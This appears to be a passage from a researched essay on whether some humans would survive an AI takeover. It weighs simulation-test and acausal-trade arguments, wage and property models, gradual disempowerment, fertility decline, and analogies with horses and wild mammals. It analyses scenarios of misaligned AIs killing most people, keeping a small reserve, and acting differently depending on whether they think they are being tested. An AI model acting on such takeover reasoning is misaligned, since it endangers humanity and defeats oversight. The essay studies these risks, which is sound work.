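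A machine that cared about its reputation would mainly have a reason to spare everyone. Observers who worked out what had happened would be unlikely to admire it for keeping ten thousand people after killing eight billion. Concern for reputation would explain keeping a small population only if the machine killed most people first and began to worry about its reputation later.

### A machine that might be in a test

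Suppose that a powerful civilisation runs simulations of worlds on the brink of an AI takeover, watches what the AI does, and rewards it in the real world if it spares people. A machine that can't tell whether its own world is a simulation has to weigh that reward against the cost of sparing people. Let *p* be the probability it gives to being in such a test. Let *r* be the reward and *c* the cost of sparing people if the world is real, both as shares of everything the machine could otherwise have. Sparing people pays when

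*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

Suppose the chance of a test is one in a million (*p* = 10⁻⁶) and the reward is a thousandth of everything (*r* = 10⁻³). The expected reward is then 10⁻⁹ of everything. If sparing people uses 10⁻¹⁰ of everything, the expected reward is ten times the loss, so the machine spares them. It doesn't spare them if doing so uses 10⁻⁸, which is ten times the expected reward.

Both losses are realistic. A machine that delayed spreading into space by half a year would lose about 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable universe to cosmic expansion. Matolcsi calculates that it would lose at most 10⁻⁸ from a year's delay if aliens were also expanding towards Earth and claiming space. So for the values of *p* and *r* chosen here, human survival could depend on whether there were distant aliens competing for space.

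The formula also assumes that every tester rewards kindness to humans. Soares asks why a simulator wouldn't instead reward a machine for being very good at achieving its own goals, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. Suppose the machine gives probability *q* to a tester who pays *s* only to machines that don't spare people. Sparing them then pays only when

*p* × *r* > *q* × *s* + (1 − *p* − *q*) × *c*

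If testers who would reward machines for keeping humans are as likely and as generous as testers who would reward them for not keeping humans, the rewards cancel out, and the machines are left only with the loss of the resources that humans use. The argument therefore works only if there is some reason to expect testers who favour humans.

### Matolcsi's offer

Matolcsi's reason is that humans could be the ones testing the machines. He imagines a civilisation like ours that keeps control of its superintelligence, spreads through space, and devotes a small part of its resources to simulating other civilisations that are about to build one. Its technology could fool a young AI that was only just clever enough to take over a world.

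To pass the test, a simulated AI that takes over must stop anyone from building a rival and otherwise leave people alone. It must also rewrite its code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must make this change before it becomes clever enough to discover where it is, and it fails if it investigates first. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe, while one that fails gets, at best, a server to run on.

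An AI that took over the real Earth couldn't rule out that it was being tested in a simulation. If it thought a test was likely enough, it would make an irreversible commitment to spare people. Later, as it spread across the galaxies, it would come to doubt that anyone would simulate so much, but it could no longer undo the commitment.

The usual example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which stands for any goal of no interest to humans. If such a machine loses one planet by sparing Earth and gains ten by passing the test, sparing Earth is the better choice when *p*, the probability that its takeover is simulated, is above one in eleven (own arithmetic). One simulated takeover for every real one would raise *p* to a half for a machine that couldn't tell them apart.

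Matolcsi wrote partly in answer to Soares, who had criticized several weaker schemes. One was to keep an AI unsure whether it had left its training simulations. Soares argued that the AI would know, because reality contains vastly more computing power than any simulation people can build. For instance, it might be very hard to fake a real stock market's response to a superintelligence's trades. Matolcsi agrees that people today couldn't build a convincing simulation, but the simulators in his proposal would have the resources of many galaxies.

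Under another scheme, the AI would give up half the universe in return for simulations through which it would receive 1% of the universe if it behaved well. Soares pointed out that the AI would end up with 51% if it accepted and the whole universe if it refused. Matolcsi's scheme avoids this problem because the AI would give up only one planet, and what it gets in return would come from a world where humans won.

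A third scheme was to make simulated AIs suffer if they disobeyed. Soares thinks a sensible AI would ignore this, because agents that give in to threats attract more of them. Matolcsi also rejects threats, mostly on moral grounds, and wants every simulated AI to be better off for having existed. But if an AI that mainly wanted to survive had needlessly harmed people, he would give it at most a 25% chance of being left running, which the AI could see as much like a threat.

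One commenter on Matolcsi's post suggested that an AI that had already won could run its own tests, using few resources to simulate its earlier self and rewarding the copies that ignored humans. Matolcsi replied that most of the resources would go to the rewards. He expects humans to offer larger ones, because some would give up several planets to save one Earth, while a machine that valued all planets equally wouldn't give up several to avoid losing one.

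### Trade without contact

Matolcsi regards his offer as basically a form of acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on what it predicts the other will do. The twin prisoner's dilemma, one of the examples in *Decisions are not about changing the world*, illustrates the idea. An agent and her twin must each choose whether to cooperate, and neither can influence the other.

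Suppose each twin can either take $1 for herself or have $10 sent to the other. Whatever her twin does, each is $1 better off taking the dollar. But the twins think alike, so they will make the same choice. They get $10 each if both send the money and $1 each if both take the dollar. A twin who knows this has a reason to send the money, although her choice doesn't cause the other's.

The same reasoning can apply to strangers if each can predict the other well and gives only when she expects the other to give. In the AI version, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips has defeated the humans in its world and gives up one planet to spare them. In another world, where the humans won, they give ten planets to a machine with the same goal. Nothing passes between the two worlds, so the first machine's only benefit is that a universe it will never see contains more paperclips. It therefore has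 to care about paperclips everywhere, not just those it can reach.

Soares stresses that a trade also requires each side's choice to depend on the other's. If the other player is a rock with "cooperate" written on it, an agent gains nothing by cooperating, because the rock would do the same anyway. People who release an AI they don't understand are much like the rock. They release it whether or not it will reciprocate, so it has no reason to. They could make a real trade only if they understood the AI's mind well enough to tell whether it would keep its word, and anyone who could do that could probably build a well-behaved AI instead.

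This is a good argument against expecting machines to show gratitude or bargain with their own makers, but it is weaker against Matolcsi's offer. Under that offer, people in another world would have superintelligent help and would reward the machine only after checking what it had done. Their choice would therefore depend on the machine's, as a trade requires.

A machine might not reason this way. Soares and Yudkowsky defend functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if its decision also determined what its copies do and what accurate predictors expect of it. Other philosophers reject this theory. A standard test is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take the first box or both. The second box contains $1,000, and a predictor has put $1 million in the first only if it expected you to leave the second. *On Functional Decision Theory* considers a version with transparent boxes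 and argues that taking both is rational, because you can see the money and are certain to get $1,000 more. The essay accepts that nearly everyone who takes only the first box leaves with $1 million, while most people who take both leave with $1,000.

A machine that considered only what its choices cause would refuse to trade with a world it couldn't affect. It might still accept Matolcsi's offer, because if it is in a test, sparing people would cause it to get the reward. Matolcsi would therefore run the simulations, although some commenters thought they added nothing to the trade. He also admits that a machine might refuse to give up a real planet for a reward from simulators it had never seen. Shrewd, practical people often react that way, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence would.

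### Who pays, and why for us

If a machine cares about total resources across worlds, the number of simulations doesn't matter. The same formula applies, but *p* is now the chance that humans rather than machines win. Suppose that chance is 10% and sparing people uses 10⁻⁸ of the machine's universe. Humans who win would have to give the machine a little over 9 × 10⁻⁸ of their own universe in return, or about one part in eleven million. If the chance were below about one in a hundred million, even giving it their whole universe wouldn't make up for the resources it used to spare people (own arithmetic).

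In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares argues that the relevant chance could be far lower than that. On the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, tiny chance events split history into branches. Someone might give humanity a 50% chance of success because she doesn't know how hard it is to control a superintelligence. But if it is very hard, nearly every branch that starts from today fails, and the few that succeed don't have enough resources to rescue the rest. If success took 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, the odds against it would be about 4 × 10²² to one, and the successful branches could hardly secure a single star for the others.

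Matolcsi replies that the winners could have split off from us 200 years ago, so long as they were still similar enough to think of the same offer. Soares accepts that the odds improve a lot over decades, since small chance events can change who is born. But he thinks more distant relatives would have far more failed civilisations to care about, and less reason to choose ours. He had raised a similar doubt in his own essay, asking why simulators would spend resources on humans rather than on giant gold obelisks.

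Matolcsi's answer seems the stronger one on this point. The argument only requires payers who are similar enough to want to help, and they could make a payment of one part in eleven million unless they were extremely rare. It is less clear that they would want to make it. For each Earth they saved, they would give up ten planets that they could have filled with happy people. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, would call that a bad deal. Matolcsi relies instead on a more ordinary wish that AI not kill his friends and their children.

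Matolcsi worries that this wish will fade once everyone he loves is safe, so he wants to commit his future self to paying. One commenter compared him to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi thought a rich adult might well keep a childhood vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on comic books. The commenter doubted it, because people who could turn every extra planet into something they valued would feel even that loss. Still, a small minority of a very rich civilisation could make the payments if the majority let them.

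Soares and Matolcsi tried to settle their dispute with a bet, but Soares conceded part of the argument while they were still drafting the terms. He had argued that those making offers to misaligned AIs couldn't work out which of these AIs really existed elsewhere, and would waste resources on AIs that never had. He now agreed that they could wait until a real species nearby was about to launch a misaligned AI and use that one as their sample. He also agreed that AIs should accept such offers if the simulations were convincing.

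But Soares thinks the scheme then amounts to aliens buying humans, which they could do by making the machine an open offer. Most such buyers would probably be following their own wishes rather than honouring a trade, so he expects any survival they bought to be strange rather than pleasant. His best guess is still that "oblivion" would follow a takeover.

### Why a few people may be enough

Machines that have a use for people can have a reason to keep only a few. Once they have enough, another billion bring no benefit, and even a slight drain on resources or a small risk of rebellion is a reason not to keep the extra people. If keeping people merely takes few resources, that alone gives machines no reason to stop at a few.

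The rewards in a test can have the same effect. Matolcsi would give ten planets to a machine that left humanity alone, and proportionally fewer if it killed people. But he would still give two planets to a machine that permanently left "some human population alive in freedom". A machine that had killed 80% of people would already be down to two planets, so on the most natural reading it could kill nearly everyone else without losing any more of its reward.

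Suppose that a machine gives up one planet if it spares everyone on Earth, gives up a thousandth of a planet if it keeps a reserve for a few thousand free people, and loses nothing by delay. The reserve is worth keeping when *p* is above about one in 2,000. Sparing everyone earns eight planets more than the reserve but gives up almost a whole planet more, so it is the better choice only when *p* is above about one in nine (own arithmetic). Between those two values, a machine that counted only planets would keep the reserve and take the rest of the Earth.

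The testers could avoid this by giving a machine no reward for keeping only a few humans alive, but then a machine that had already killed most people would have much less reason to spare the rest.

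## Economic and population models of a slow decline

The human population could also become small without a war or any machine deciding to keep only a few people. Machines might take over people's jobs, then their property and political influence. The population could then fall because many people were too poor to survive, or because comfortable people had few children. Economists have modelled the loss of wages in some detail, but most of their models are of little use for estimating how many people would be left.

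### Why trade doesn't guarantee a living

The usual reason to expect people to keep earning is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that make hotdogs and buns.

| | Time to make 10 hotdogs | Time to make 15 buns | Time to make 30 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours |
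| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours |

Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. But Freedonia gives up 2.25 buns for each hotdog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5, so Sylvania should concentrate on hotdogs. If Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and swaps 15 of them for 30 of Freedonia's buns, each country still ends up with 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Freedonia now works 25 hours instead of 26, and Sylvania works 45 instead of 50.

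Now suppose that Freedonia's workers are machines. A Sylvanian makes one hotdog an hour, and a machine makes one in 36 minutes, so nobody will pay her more for an hour's work than 36 minutes of machine time costs. If machine time costs $10 an hour, she can earn up to $6. If manufacturers keep copying machines until an hour of machine time costs five cents, she can earn at most three cents (own arithmetic). The principle still holds, because she is better off trading than making her own buns.

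Three cents an hour might be enough if hotdogs took only labour to make, because their price would fall too. But food also takes land and energy, and copying machines doesn't create more of either. If the ingredients of a hotdog cost a dollar, she would have to work for more than 30 hours to buy one. Yudkowsky objects that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. It doesn't show that a worker produces enough to pay for her own upkeep. After cars arrived, many horses no longer produced enough to cover theirs.

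Machines would compete with people for farmland. Crops turn roughly 1% of sunlight into food, while solar panels turn about 20% into electricity. The land that feeds one person, who runs on 100 watts, could therefore power about twenty 100-watt machines (own arithmetic). Leaving aside the price of the machines, a landowner seeking the most profit would grow food for a worker only if her work were worth more than that of all twenty machines.

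### Barnett's wage model

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the argument with a standard model of production. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. The economy's output is

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ

where *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents add up to one. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. This falls as labour grows, because each worker has less capital and land to work with.

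For illustration, let the exponents be 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If AGI multiplies the labour supply by a thousand and nothing else changes, wages fall by 94%. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages fall by half, and only because the supply of land is fixed (own arithmetic).

Better technology could make up for the shortage of land, and Barnett finds it plausible that wages will hold up or even rise for many years after AGI arrives. But he doesn't think technology can improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once improvement slows, more machines would mean lower wages. He guesses a one-in-three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100.

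How far scarce land would reduce wages depends heavily on land's exponent in the formula. Suppose wages would have to fall fiftyfold to reach subsistence and technology stays the same. Labour and capital would then have to grow about 460,000-fold if land's exponent is 0.3, or about 10¹⁷-fold if it is 0.1. The Sun couldn't power the workers in the second case at 100 watts each (own arithmetic). So the long-run part of Barnett's argument is weaker than it looks if land matters as little as it does in a modern economy. It is stronger if people need some minimum amount of land for food and machines can outbid them for it, which the formula doesn't capture.

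In his model, human populations also lose an economic protection they used to have. In an economy with only human workers, when wages fall below subsistence, workers starve, labour becomes scarce and wages rise again. If machines can do the same work, wages can fall as low as the cost of running a machine. Even if the human population then shrank by half, wages would not rise, because more machines could replace the lost workers.

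All this applies only if machines can do everything. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that as long as some essential tasks need human thought, human work limits output and stays valuable. Once machines can do those tasks too, people keep their jobs only while they are cheaper than machines. Some customers might still insist on a human priest or singer, but most of those customers would be human and would need an income themselves.

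### Living on property

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse under full automation but most people to become much richer, because they will live on investments, rents and government payments. The three run a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a stake in this prediction being true.

They compare the world after automation to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month. All of humanity could then be in the citizens' position, supported by trillions of digital workers and robots. They calculate that if output and tax revenue grew only tenfold, the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year.

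Barnett and colleagues accept that people who own almost nothing before automation might starve. They think this risk is small for citizens of rich democracies, because their governments have spent a growing share of national income on welfare for a century. Most people live outside rich democracies, though, and the essay gives less reason to think they would avoid starvation. If only shareholders and the citizens of generous states survived, the world's population could be much smaller than today's, but it would still number in the hundreds of millions.

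The economist Robin Hanson has worked out the most detailed version of this retirement. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), most workers are "ems", computer models of scanned human brains that run about a thousand times faster than people and can copy themselves. Their population grows towards trillions, their wages fall to the cost of running them, and their economy doubles every month or faster. Ems crowd into a few hot, dense cities, while humans own most of the rest of the Earth and live comfortably on their investments in the em economy.

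An economy that doubles every month grows about 17-million-fold in two years. If machine owners reinvested everything while humans spent a tenth of their returns, human wealth would still grow about three-million-fold, but humanity's share of the total would fall by about four-fifths (own arithmetic). People could therefore become steadily less important and still be very rich, as long as someone enforced their claims to that wealth.

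Econlib, an economics website, quotes Hanson as expecting a high standard of living for the "tiny fraction of future humans who are not robots". The fraction is tiny because he counts ems as humans and expects them to vastly outnumber biological people. Eight billion people among eight trillion ems would be about a tenth of a percent of the total, so the fraction could be tiny even if the biological population had not shrunk.

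A comfortable retirement may also not last. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says the age of ems might last only a year or two, and that he doesn't know what would follow. Two years would feel like two thousand to an em running at a thousand times human speed. Hanson thinks the main danger to humans is that this would leave time for wars or revolutions among the ems. He hopes retired ems, who run slowly and face similar risks, would help humans keep the peace.

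### Would machines respect human property?

Hanson answers that people should care more about whether machines obey the law than about what they value. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes him comparing the choice of future robots to that of a country to retire in. A pensioner with no skills to offer mostly wants the locals to respect property rights. He argues that if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with people, breaking it to rob humans would endanger that peace.

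In the AI safety podcast interview *AXRP: Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi proposes giving AIs property rights because AIs that own property would not want to weaken property rights in general by stealing everything humans own. In *The case for AI property rights*, he applies the argument even to a machine that wants only paperclips. If there are many AIs and none can win a revolution alone, such a machine might get more paperclips by working and trading than by fighting. Companies would also have a stronger commercial reason to align AIs that could demand wages, since only an aligned AI would choose to pay back the cost of its training.

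Salib and Goldstein (2026) reach a similar conclusion from game theory. They argue that under present law, humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by disempowering or destroying the other, even though the conflict would greatly harm both. They propose letting AIs make contracts and hold property, as companies can, so that each side would lose future trade by attacking.

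This is a plausible reason for peace while humans still have something to sell. It gets weaker as human labour loses its value, because the gains from trade shrink too. Humans would then depend on property rights being useful to the machines, which might be able to keep those rights for themselves without extending them to humans. Assadi acknowledges that his argument works only if the AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to a different rule. He considers one rule that gives property only to a single superintelligence, and another that gives it only to entities that can coordinate better than any human. The second rule would let machines take everything people own while keeping their own property secure.

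Any such line might make machines worry about where the next one would be drawn. Older AIs in particular might fear that newer ones would treat them as obsolete too, so they would have a reason to defend the rights of anyone whose work was no longer worth much. That would help humans only if the older AIs still had some power and couldn't get the same security from a promise limited to machines.

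The comparison with pensioners is less reassuring than Hanson makes it sound. Young people leave the old alone partly because they expect to be old themselves, and partly because the old are their parents and grandparents. Ems would at least be copies of people, and might feel some loyalty to human relatives. An AI built in another way would never expect to become human and might not care about humans.

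### When institutions no longer need people

Machines could take people's property legally if the law changed. For example, a land tax could apply equally to everyone. If land prices rose with a machine economy that doubled every month, a family living on a farm would owe more each month than it could earn, and would have to sell.

Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to take part. Businesses need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. When AI can fill those roles, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people, even if no AI attempts a takeover. The losses also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer employ people might lobby for laws that suit machines, and a government funded by taxes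 from those companies would have little reason to refuse.

A strong objection to relying on the history of welfare spending is that governments expanded welfare during a century in which most adults could vote, strike or fight, and in which the economy would have stopped without them. Qatar's citizens are safe among a mostly foreign workforce because the citizens control the state. If machines ran the police, the army and the tax office, humans might be more like a royal family whose servants had taken over the whole government.

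Still, institutions don't immediately abandon everyone they no longer need. States support people who are too old or ill to work again, partly out of habit and moral belief. AIs might carry on such habits if people had trained them to. A commenter on Dwarkesh Podcast's *Give AIs a stake in the future* doubts that this would last, because a culture that develops through AI thinking wouldn't favour human values by default, and expects people to be talked into giving up control.

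Gradual disempowerment explains how machines could come to hold power without a takeover, but it leaves open how many people would remain. Institutions that had stopped serving people might neglect them until most of them died, or keep paying small pensions to billions of people because nobody had a reason to stop.

### A ruler with subjects

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) asks what happens if humans have lost all control but still produce something a machine wants. He adapts economists' models of rulers and bandits, who often could take everything but usually don't. His example is a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc to make paperclips.

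If there are several such machines in different places, people can move away from the greediest one. Each machine then has a reason to take only part of their zinc, so that they stay. If there is only one machine and no escape, it still has a reason to hold back, because people who lose everything stop mining. Let *S* be what the machine gets by taking everything this year, *s* what it gets in each later year after doing so, and *T* what it gets every year from a moderate tax. Let δ, a number between zero and one, be how much it values next year's zinc relative to this year's. It prefers to tax people when

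δ × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If *S* is 100 tonnes, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, the machine taxes people whenever δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be far more patient than that, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He argues that even if it enslaved people, it might give them food, healthcare and education to keep them productive.

In Thompson's third model, the machine has only one chance to take anything. People can then refuse to mine more zinc than they need for themselves, because the machine can't steal what they haven't mined. If the machine is patient enough, it pays them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the machine, they can't leave, and the machine is too impatient to care about future output.

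These models leave out the possibility that the machine could get more zinc without the people. Suppose it could replace the human miners with robots that produced 50 tonnes a year, 10 more than it collects in tax, and that clearing people off the land would use up the equivalent of 200 tonnes. A machine with δ above 0.95 would remove the people, because it would value the extra 10 tonnes a year at more than 200 tonnes (own arithmetic), while a less patient machine would keep them. Patience therefore endangers workers who yield less than their replacements would, although it protects more valuable ones.

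Thompson replies that humans would keep a comparative advantage in simple work, which would free the machine for more important problems. This holds if the machine has a fixed amount of thinking time. If it can copy itself or build robots, the problem in the hotdog example returns, because it would compare the miners with the robots that could run on the same land and energy. Thompson also considers a self-sufficient machine that harms people only as a side effect, and suggests that they could bribe it to stop, though they would need to have something it wanted.

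The ruler's model doesn't favour a small population either. A ruler that lives on taxes usually wants more taxpayers. It would want a small population only if a few people could supply everything it needed from humans, or if most of the land were worth more uninhabited.

### Growth and the risk of extinction

Growiec and Prettner model what happens after machines take over decision-making. Let *m*(*t*) be the risk of extinction at time *t*, as a rate per year. The chance that humanity is still alive at that time is

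*M*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ *m*(*s*) d*s*)

and adding up *M*(*t*) over all future years gives humanity's expected lifespan. With a constant risk of one in a thousand per year, for example, the expected lifespan is a thousand years.

The paper describes five ways for this to go wrong. The machines might not care about people, and everyone would die immediately. They might leave out something people need, such as oxygen, or produce something deadly, and people would survive until the machines had the technology to do so. Rapid growth might have side effects that gradually become more dangerous, including pollution and people's loss of purpose. Or the machines might stop working after people had forgotten how to live without them.

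The fourth of these gives a gradual decline in humanity's chances. In one version, the risk rises with the logarithm of consumption, so steady growth makes it rise in a straight line. If consumption starts at the model's minimum and grows at a rate *g*, the expected lifespan is

√(π / 2ε*g*)

where ε measures how dangerous growth is. With ε at 0.001 and growth of 30% a year, the risk after ten years is still only 0.3% a year, but humanity lasts just 72 years on average. With growth of 5%, it lasts about 177 years (own arithmetic). Nobody has measured ε, so these are illustrations of how a small risk builds up and not forecasts. They do bear on whether a surviving population would last, since a fast-growing machine economy could be dangerous to people even if the machines wished them well.

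Growiec and Prettner count permanent disempowerment as "doom" alongside extinction, but their welfare calculations assume that doom kills everyone. In their example with 30% growth and fairly cautious preferences, a planner who wanted the best for humanity would accept about a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction in return for the benefits of advanced AI (the text gives 0.0028%, but the accompanying table lists 0.0028 as a probability). The planner would presumably accept a higher risk if ten million people survived, but the model doesn't include that case.

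Population size matters in Growiec and Prettner's discussion of what a well-meaning machine should maximise. Maximising total wellbeing would favour a huge population, while maximising average wellbeing would favour a small one, which they note the machine might pursue through anything from birth control to killing. The goal of maximising average wellbeing is one of the few economic reasons to expect a small population in particular.

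A simplified version of their formula shows how such a machine might choose. Suppose it has a fixed amount of resources to share equally among *N* people, and wants to maximise

*N*ᵛ × ln(*c*)

where *c* is each person's consumption as a multiple of subsistence. The exponent *v* is one if the machine cares about total wellbeing and zero if it cares only about the average. The best choice is to give each person *e* raised to the power 1/*v* times subsistence. If there is enough for ten billion people at subsistence, a machine with *v* = 1 would choose about 3.7 billion people. With *v* at 0.145, it would choose ten million, each with a thousand times what they needed to live (own arithmetic). A machine with far more to share would choose far more people for the same *v*. So this produces a small population only if the machine cares very little about numbers or sets aside very little for humans.

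### How fast low birth rates shrink a population

The human population could also become small while people live well. The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates, and a rate of about 2.1 keeps a population steady. The rate worldwide is now slightly above that and falling. It is around 1.4 in the European Union and has been as low as about 0.7 in South Korea.

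If the rate stays at *F* and a generation lasts 30 years, a population that peaks at 10 billion will number about

10 billion × (*F*/2.1)^(*t*/30)

after *t* years. The table shows how long it takes to reach different sizes (own arithmetic). It ignores the delay while large older generations live out their lives, and assumes that the rate never changes.

| Total fertility rate | Years to 1 billion | Years to 100 million | Years to 10 million | Years to 5,000 |
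|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 450 | 900 | 1,340 | 2,820 |
| 1.4 | 170 | 340 | 510 | 1,070 |
| 1.0 | 90 | 190 | 280 | 590 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 130 | 190 | 400 |

Ordinary European birth rates, kept up for five centuries, would produce a small population. In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso expect the world's population to peak within decades and then fall. They argue that it won't level off by itself, because national birth rates that have dropped well below replacement have not returned to it and stayed there.

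If fertility stayed at 1.4 children per woman, the population would keep falling after it reached ten million. It would drop to 5,000 about 560 years later and then disappear.

It is uncertain whether machines would push birth rates down further. Barnett and colleagues describe how children in farming societies started work as young as five, until machinery made their labour unnecessary. Children then became an expense, which is one common explanation for smaller families. Automation could remove another practical reason to have children, since people with secure machine-funded pensions wouldn't need children to support them in old age. Machines might also provide company that competes with marriage and family life. On the other hand, if nobody worked, parents wouldn't have to give up earnings or a career to raise children, as many do now.

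### What could stop the fall

A population with a low average birth rate can still include groups that are growing quickly. The Amish in North America and ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel have kept having large families while the societies around them had small ones. Suppose that women in a group of one million people have four children each, all of whom stay in the group, while women among the other 10 billion people have 1.4. The group would outnumber everyone else after about 260 years. On these assumptions, the total population would fall to about 550 million and then grow again (own arithmetic), so it would never decline to ten million.

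The result depends on how many children stay in the group and live as their parents did. For the group to grow, the number of children per woman multiplied by the share who stay has to be more than 2.1. If women have four children on average and half of the children leave and adopt the majority's habits, only two per woman stay, and the group slowly shrinks. A group with six children per woman would still double every generation if it lost 30% of them.

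Demographers who expect a recovery argue that people from large families tend to have more children themselves, through upbringing and genes. People who want children leave more descendants, so the wish to have them should become more common. Spears, Geruso and colleagues reply that this would lead to a recovery only if the link between parents' and children's family sizes were strong and the high-fertility groups stayed above replacement. They add that many groups that once had large families no longer do.

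Over a few generations, either side of this dispute could prove right. Over five centuries, the case for a recovery looks stronger, because it takes only one group that resists whatever lowers birth rates elsewhere. Machines could make a recovery less likely if they could persuade or entertain almost anyone, including the children of strict religious communities, or more likely if they left such communities alone and gave them everything they needed.

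Longer lives would slow the decline, but how much depends on how long people can have children. If people live to 150 but have the same number of children at the same ages, the population is larger at every point, but each generation is still smaller than the last. If they have children later, so that the average generation lasts 40 years instead of 30, a population with a fertility rate of 1.4 takes 680 years instead of 510 to fall to ten million. The effect would be much bigger if medicine ended ageing, as Barnett and colleagues think it might. If accidents then killed one person in a thousand each year and nobody had children, 10 billion people would take about 6,900 years to fall to ten million (own arithmetic). A couple would also have centuries to have the two children needed to replace themselves.

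Machines could help more directly by doing most of the work of raising children. Robots could get up at night, cook and drive children to school, and artificial wombs could replace pregnancy. This would help a lot if people have fewer children than they want because children are exhausting and expensive, but very little if they don't want more. A keeper trying to increase the population could also create and raise children who had no human parents, and birth rates among existing people would then no longer determine how many humans there were.

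## Comparisons with animals and conquered peoples

No one has seen machines take over a world, so both sides of the argument cite cases in which a stronger group met a weaker one. Horses, whales and the peoples of the Amazon all suffered huge losses as economies changed or expanded around them, but all still exist. How reassuring this is depends on why some survived and whether machines would have the same reasons to spare people.

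### Working horses

American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, according to the US Department of Agriculture report *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959). Between 1920 and 1954, the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 to nearly 4.7 million (Southeast AgNet, 2026). Tractors worked faster and more cheaply. In one study from the American South, they cut operating costs by up to half for some jobs.

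The horse and mule population fell faster over time, from about 3% a year before 1940 to 6% in the 1940s and 10% in the 1950s (own arithmetic). At first, farmers could shrink their herds just by breeding fewer foals. Later they sent many more animals to slaughter. The number killed for animal food in inspected plants equalled 6% of that year's fall in population in 1940 and 49% in 1956. Most of the meat went to dogs and cats.

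Many of the horses and mules left in the 1950s lived on small cotton and tobacco farms whose owners couldn't afford a tractor. Two-thirds of the farms that used horses or mules in 1956 used them on fewer than ten days that year. American horse and mule numbers kept falling until the 1970s and then slowly recovered, according to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*. By then most horse owners kept them for pleasure.

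Mules had fewer admirers, and their number in the United States fell from nearly 6 million in 1925 to 28,000 in 2007, according to *6 Million Mules* (Klinkenborg, 2017). The 2007 figure looks low, but even ten times as many would mean a fall of 95%. Mules are almost always sterile, so there are only as many as people choose to breed.

Soares accepts in *But why would the AI kill us?* that horses survived after they stopped being useful because some people enjoy having them around. He thinks humans could survive for the same reason, but only if a machine enjoyed having people around more than anything else it could make from the same matter. The history of horses supports him, since it shows that fondness for a species can replace an economic need for it but gives no reason to expect machines to be fond of people.

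### Wild mammals

*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million tonnes, according to a summary by the Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon works. Humans now make up 36% of mammal biomass, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025).

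Estimates of the weight of wild mammals are uncertain. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023) estimated 20 million tonnes for land species, with a range of 13 to 38 million. Critics who scaled up from local population densities reached 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues replied in *Reply to Santini et al* (2024) that about 85% of that weight came from ten species and that the method gave far larger populations than specialists accept. Even if the critics were right, those 158 species would weigh only a twentieth as much as humans and their domesticated animals.

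Our World in Data's *Wild mammals have declined by 85% since the rise of humans* (2021) describes how people hunted wild mammals or turned their habitats into farmland. Farmers mostly had nothing against the animals they displaced, and nobody planned the harm. Soares expects this kind of harm from an indifferent machine.

Some optimists think such cases are unrepresentative. Humans ignore most species, including nearly all plankton, and avoid others. People could probably do great damage to jellyfish if they made it a priority, but a swimmer who meets one swims away. These optimists argue that greater ability also makes it easier to avoid a weaker species or cooperate with it, and that there is no reason to assume a more capable machine would be more inclined to kill.

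Since 1850, as people gained more energy and better machinery, they took more land, and the total weight of wild mammals fell by about 70%. People have mostly left plankton and jellyfish alone because nobody farms or builds where they live. A machine economy that needed land, metals and sunlight would compete with humans for resources they depend on.

Whales are a better example for optimists. The total weight of marine mammals has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, but only about 2% of their species have died out, and their total weight has risen moderately in recent decades. Most countries gave up commercial whaling in the 1980s, long after they had found other sources of oil, when stopping cost them little. Whales benefited from losing their economic value because people had valued them only dead, whereas the same loss hurt horses, which people had fed and bred for work.

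### Species that captivity saved

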